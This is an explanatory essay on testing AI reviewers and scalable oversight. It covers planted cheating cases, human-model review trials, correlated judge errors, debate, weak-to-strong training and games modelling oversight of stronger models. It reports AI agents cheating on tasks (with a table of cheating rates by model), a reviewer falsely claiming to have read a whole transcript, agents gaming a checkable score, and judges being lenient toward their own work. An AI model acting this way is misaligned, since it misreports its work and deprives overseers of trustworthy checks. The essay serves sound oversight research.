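Measuring how often a reviewer misses problems requires cases with known answers. One way to get them is to plant opportunities to cheat, known as honeypots. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable cheats to a well-known set of coding tasks, so that a program can tell whether an agent used one. The resulting transcripts can test a reviewer without anyone reading them first. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) instead alters real sentences from AI-written research reports, introducing kinds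 of error seen in actual reports. The researchers only had to confirm that each change made the sentence wrong, which is much easier than checking an unfamiliar claim.

Real cases are more convincing but harder to collect. UK AISI tested a cheating monitor on examples that people had found by hand, and still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. The examples people found may be easier to detect than those they missed. The US standards agency NIST had people validate each case of successful cheating it reported, but warns that its tool may have missed others.

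A measured miss rate of 10 percent has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points with 100 harmful cases and 3 points with 400. The company should keep the cases out of training data and hold some back to test later versions of the model.

People working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model should then all review comparable cases. The people should have their usual time limits and workload, because the model would be replacing their everyday reviewing. If they get a whole afternoon for 20 transcripts, the test will measure their best work instead.

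### A trial with scarce expert readers

Breast cancer screening offers a good example of such a test. In standard screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. In Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, Kristina Lång, who worked on a trial of AI-supported screening, cites staff shortages as a reason to consider using AI support.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's results. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening or to screening in which an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. The system also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

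The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of the last screening. Some of these tumors grew after the screening. The screening missed others, which came to light whether or not a radiologist had any doubts. The researchers decided in advance that the AI group would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 percent higher than in the standard group.

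| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times that of the standard group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI support passed the test because the upper end of that interval was below the limit of 1.20. The result doesn't establish that AI support reduced interval cancers, and is consistent with a rise of up to 18 percent. Although the study included many women, the comparison used only about 175 interval cancers.

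AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent, though its headline is wrong about interval cancers. If standard screening takes two readings per woman, a 44 percent cut leaves about 1.1 readings per woman. Each mammogram was still read by at least one radiologist.

An AI company can copy the trial's random assignment, its limit set in advance, and its use of an outcome that doesn't depend on the reviewers' own opinions. But it can't wait as long for results. The trial began enrolling women in April 2021 and reported interval cancers in January 2026, by which time a frontier developer would have replaced its reviewing model many times. To get a quick answer, a company needs to test the model on cases where the correct answer is already known. It also has to add new cases as agents change, because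 agents, unlike tumors, can learn to avoid detection.

### When a person checks a model's work

The Swedish trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI or held it back. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined experiments on many kinds of work to compare people, generative AI and the two together. They measured the differences with Hedges' g:

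g = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation of individual results,

with a small correction for small samples. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means that one group scored 5 points higher on average.

Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, or 5.3 points on the 10-point scale), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35, or 3.5 points).

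The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons because most experiments didn't test the AI alone, and those that did may differ from the rest. Choosing the better performer after seeing the scores also slightly overstates its ability, since luck affects the scores. Still, the confidence interval runs from −0.52 to −0.18, and the same researchers found a g of −0.23 in 2024 for mostly older kinds of AI. Results varied widely between experiments, so a company can't assume that its reviewers will do worse with a model than the model would alone.

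A company can't assume that a human check adds protection. Suppose a model catches 90 of 100 harmful transcripts, and a person sees each verdict and can overrule it. If the person finds three of the ten misses but wrongly dismisses eight correct alarms, together they catch 85. If the person approves every verdict, they catch 90, the same as the model alone. A person may still have to sign off for legal reasons or to take responsibility, but the company should not count the signature as a second safeguard until it has tested the person and the model together.

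Dividing the work between people and AI seems to help. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination did better, relative both to people alone and to whichever of the two performed better alone, when each handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation across very different experiments, so it doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, but it suggests a better test for a company to run. For instance, a model could collect every passage about a deleted file, and a person could decide, before seeing the model's opinion, whether the user had authorized the deletion. The company could also let a person add alarms freely but require a second opinion to dismiss one.

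AutoAnalysis is itself a case of delegated review, in which AI agents found the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage as a "sanity check" and had an agent from another model family check more. They caution that the two families may make similar errors.

### Correlated errors

If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of harmful items and their misses are independent, both will miss 1 percent. If they fail on the same items, both will miss 10 percent, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Most pairs fall somewhere between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. For reviewers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors,

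missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

| Correlation between errors | Missed by both, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

The two middle correlations come from real models. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But mixing families barely changed how often both models in a pair accepted a false claim. The rate fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one kind of classifier and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another, because the models' individual accuracy mattered at least as much. In the formula, halving both miss rates to 5 percent at a correlation of 0.36 lowers the joint rate to 2 percent, while halving the correlation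 instead lowers it to 2.6 percent. A company therefore shouldn't accept a much weaker second reviewer just because another company made it.

Large panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For k judges with an average error correlation ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

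effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9 percent of questions, whereas independent judges of that quality would almost never all be wrong together.

*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a more favorable result on labels for online products. Its panel of 21 judge configurations was largely redundant, worth only 2.6 independent votes, but it beat every single judge. A company often doesn't know in advance which judge is best, so a small panel can protect it against choosing a bad one.

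More capable models may share more mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies. Using a different kind of automated judge may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized judging model, even when the researchers warned them about that model's known weaknesses.

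A model acting as a judge will also mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges grade 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

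Models are also more lenient toward work presented as their own. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models judged an action as safer when it was attributed to them than when the identical action was not. The effect was strongest when the model had just produced the action. A coding agent is therefore a poor reviewer of a change it made earlier in the same session. Reviewing the change in a new session, without the earlier conversation, removes one cause of leniency but not the blind spots that the two sessions share.

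A company can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept "the user authorized this deletion" and "the user did not authorize this deletion", they share at least one error. The method misses errors when both models consistently accept only the false claim, so the more consistent a model is, the fewer of its errors the method detects.

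### From double review to spot checks

A model that does well on known cases can move to real work, where a person and the model first review the same items. The person should decide before seeing the model's verdict. Suppose both catch 72 harmful items, the person alone catches 8, and the model alone catches 18. If their misses are independent, an estimate of the number both missed is

8 × 18 / 72 = 2.

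This implies miss rates of 20 percent for the person and 10 percent for the model. If those were the true rates but the errors had a correlation of 0.36, about 6 in 100 cases would get past both reviewers instead of 2. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum, and the company still needs planted cases.

The company can then reduce human review in stages. A person might review every item at first, then one in five, then one in twenty. With 1,000 items a week at ten minutes each, human review time would fall from 167 hours a week to 33 and then to 8. Before each reduction, the company could require the model to miss no more than 5 of 100 new planted cases. A model with a true miss rate of 10 percent would have about a 6 percent chance of passing, and one with a true miss rate of 3 percent would have about a 92 percent chance.

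Managers need to set this rule in advance because repeating the test gives a model more chances to pass. If they try four times with new cases and accept the first success, the model that misses 10 percent has a 21 percent chance of passing. They should also specify in the rule what restores full double review, such as a new version of the model, a change in the agents it reviews, or a confirmed serious miss. The company can do that extra reading only if it has kept some reviewers available.

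At the last stage, the random sample of real items will contain few harmful ones, so the 3/n rule limits how low a miss rate the sample can demonstrate. Planted cases measure the miss rate more precisely for dangers the company has thought of, but the random sample can reveal dangers it hasn't.

Models can't supply most of the right answers for these tests. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the required amount of correctly labeled data by more than half. A test that would need 400 expert verdicts without the judge still needs at least 200 with it.

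### Choosing the reviewing model

A reviewing model can also cheat on the review itself. An agent that has to read a very long transcript might search it for a few keywords and report that it read everything. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, shows how much models differ in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results from the same test.

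| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

At these rates, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on about 8 of 1,000 jobs and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 628. A company that chose its reviewer model on price alone could lose most of its oversight without noticing, because a cheating reviewer still returns a verdict on every item.

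The tests covered agents doing tasks such as freeing up storage, so the rates may differ for review work. Small gaps between models' rates mean little because the estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same rate as Fable 5.2, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private tests to AI developers.

Models rank differently depending on the risk being tested. A reviewer also has to resist prompt injections in the transcripts it reads. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest against such attacks, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheated least. A reviewer may also miss mistakes made by agents similar to it, so even if GPT-6.2 Astra is the most honest model in the table, it may overlook the mistakes of another copy of itself. A company can use published results to rule out the worst candidates,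 then test the rest on transcripts from its own agents.

### Experts as auditors

Everything so far applies only when someone can establish the right answer. As models take on harder work, even experts may be unable to tell whether a result is correct. Researchers have proposed several ways for models to help people judge such work.

The simplest option is a model-written critique, which points out possible errors and gives the evidence for them. A reviewer can then check specific objections instead of searching the whole work for flaws. In a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, people compared critiques of code that contained naturally occurring errors and preferred the model's critique to a person's 63 percent of the time. The model also invented problems, but people working with it invented fewer than it did alone.

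Huang and colleagues obtained a larger improvement on a harder task. They recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports about their own fields. Each specialist had published on the subject and knew that hidden tests would affect their pay. The specialists judged only 60.8 percent of the 143 test claims correctly. Because 120 of these claims contained planted errors, rejecting every claim would have scored 84 percent. Most of the specialists' mistakes must therefore have been planted errors they missed.

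The specialists then audited the work of AI agents. When an agent disagreed with the current verdict on a claim, it had to submit its evidence, and a specialist decided whether this evidence was stronger than the existing justification. After three rounds with increasingly strong agents, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9 percent.

In the first of these rounds, the audited verdicts were right on 80 percent of the hidden claims, compared with 61 percent for the specialists' own verdicts and 73 percent for the agent's. The specialists accepted the agent's correction on 22 percent of the claims, resisted a wrong verdict from it on 13 percent, and were misled by one on 3 percent. Most human-AI combinations in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis failed to improve on both the human and the AI in this way. Comparing two pieces of evidence may suit people better than approving or rejecting a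 verdict presented without evidence.

The main objection is that the audit depends on the agent to find the problem. The specialists corrected none of the 11 percent of claims that they and the agent both got wrong. An auditor relying on METR's analysis agents, which adopted the viewpoint of the agents they studied, would have missed problems in a similar way. The experiment also had no group that spent the extra time rechecking claims without an agent, so some of the improvement may be due to familiarity with the reports.

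The auditing took fairly little expert time. Building the full set of 944 claims took over 400 expert hours, or about 25 minutes per claim. Experts spent about two-thirds of their time on the test claims in the initial unaided pass, and each later round took less time as fewer disputes remained. In a simulation, auditing a random three-quarters of the disputes in each round still gave a final accuracy of 89.5 percent, but auditing a quarter gave only 76.2 percent. Huang and colleagues plan to let agents do most future audits and to bring experts back whenever more than 5 percent of the verdicts have changed.

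### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Each model can win by exposing the other's errors, so the judge needs to follow only the points in dispute. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent can attack any part of an argument.

Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help. The accuracy of model judges rose from 48 to 76 percent. The debaters could support their arguments with quotations that the judges could trust, a large advantage that is missing when the dispute is about whether an experiment was well designed.

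The best-known objection to debate is that a dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a flaw that the honest debater cannot locate. The judge then has to weigh a detailed case against a vague complaint. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate designed to prevent this. One model breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to find the exact flaw. They proved that honest debaters can succeed under certain assumptions, including that tiny changes in those estimates don't affect the argument too much. Nobody knows how often real safety arguments meet that condition.

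### Training strong models with weaker supervisors

Weak-to-strong training starts from the idea that a capable model may already know the right answer and only needs to learn which of its abilities to use. Researchers have a weaker model label examples, with mistakes, and train a stronger one on the labels. The weaker model stands in for people who supervise a model more capable than they are. The usual measure is

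share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, training has recovered half of the gap.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports the strongest result, which came from AI agents working on the method itself. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing techniques and recovered 23 percent of the gap between two small open models. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 percent in about 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

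People had chosen the problem and given the agents a score they could check at any time, much as researchers chose the questions in *TasteVal*. Some agents tried to raise the score without solving the problem, and one found the right answers to coding questions by running the code. The agents' best method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. The experiment shows that agents can search quickly for better oversight methods when success is measurable. Bowkis and colleagues' warning concerns the rest of alignment research, where people must judge what counts as success.

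In weak-to-strong training, the student may learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that students gained more when their knowledge differed from the supervisor's. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, which could leave future students less to gain. Researchers can calculate the recovered share only because they have the correct answers, which people supervising a more capable model would lack.

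### How oversight scales with the gap in ability

In 2025, Engels and colleagues tried to predict how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a stronger model. They treated oversight as a game and gave each side a rating for that game, as chess players have. The chance that the overseer wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((model's rating − overseer's rating) / 400)).

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9 percent of the time. These ratings rise with general ability, but at different rates for different roles and games. They don't rise at all while a player is too weak to play sensibly or when it already plays almost perfectly. The same gap in general ability can therefore be a much more serious problem in some kinds of oversight than in others.

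The researchers also studied chains in which people trust one model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. A chain makes each gap smaller, but every step has to work. Five independent steps that each succeed 95 percent of the time all succeed only 77 percent of the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates:

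| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Reach the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a deliberately planted flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a stronger model under control in a simulated conflict | 9.4% |

These games are simplified, and a real overseer can have advantages they leave out, such as access to the model's reasoning, more computing time, or the power to stop a run. AuditBench, for example, showed how much the right tool can improve an auditor's chances. The estimates could also be too optimistic. If the models in a chain share blind spots, a flaw that gets past the first overseer is more likely to get past the others.
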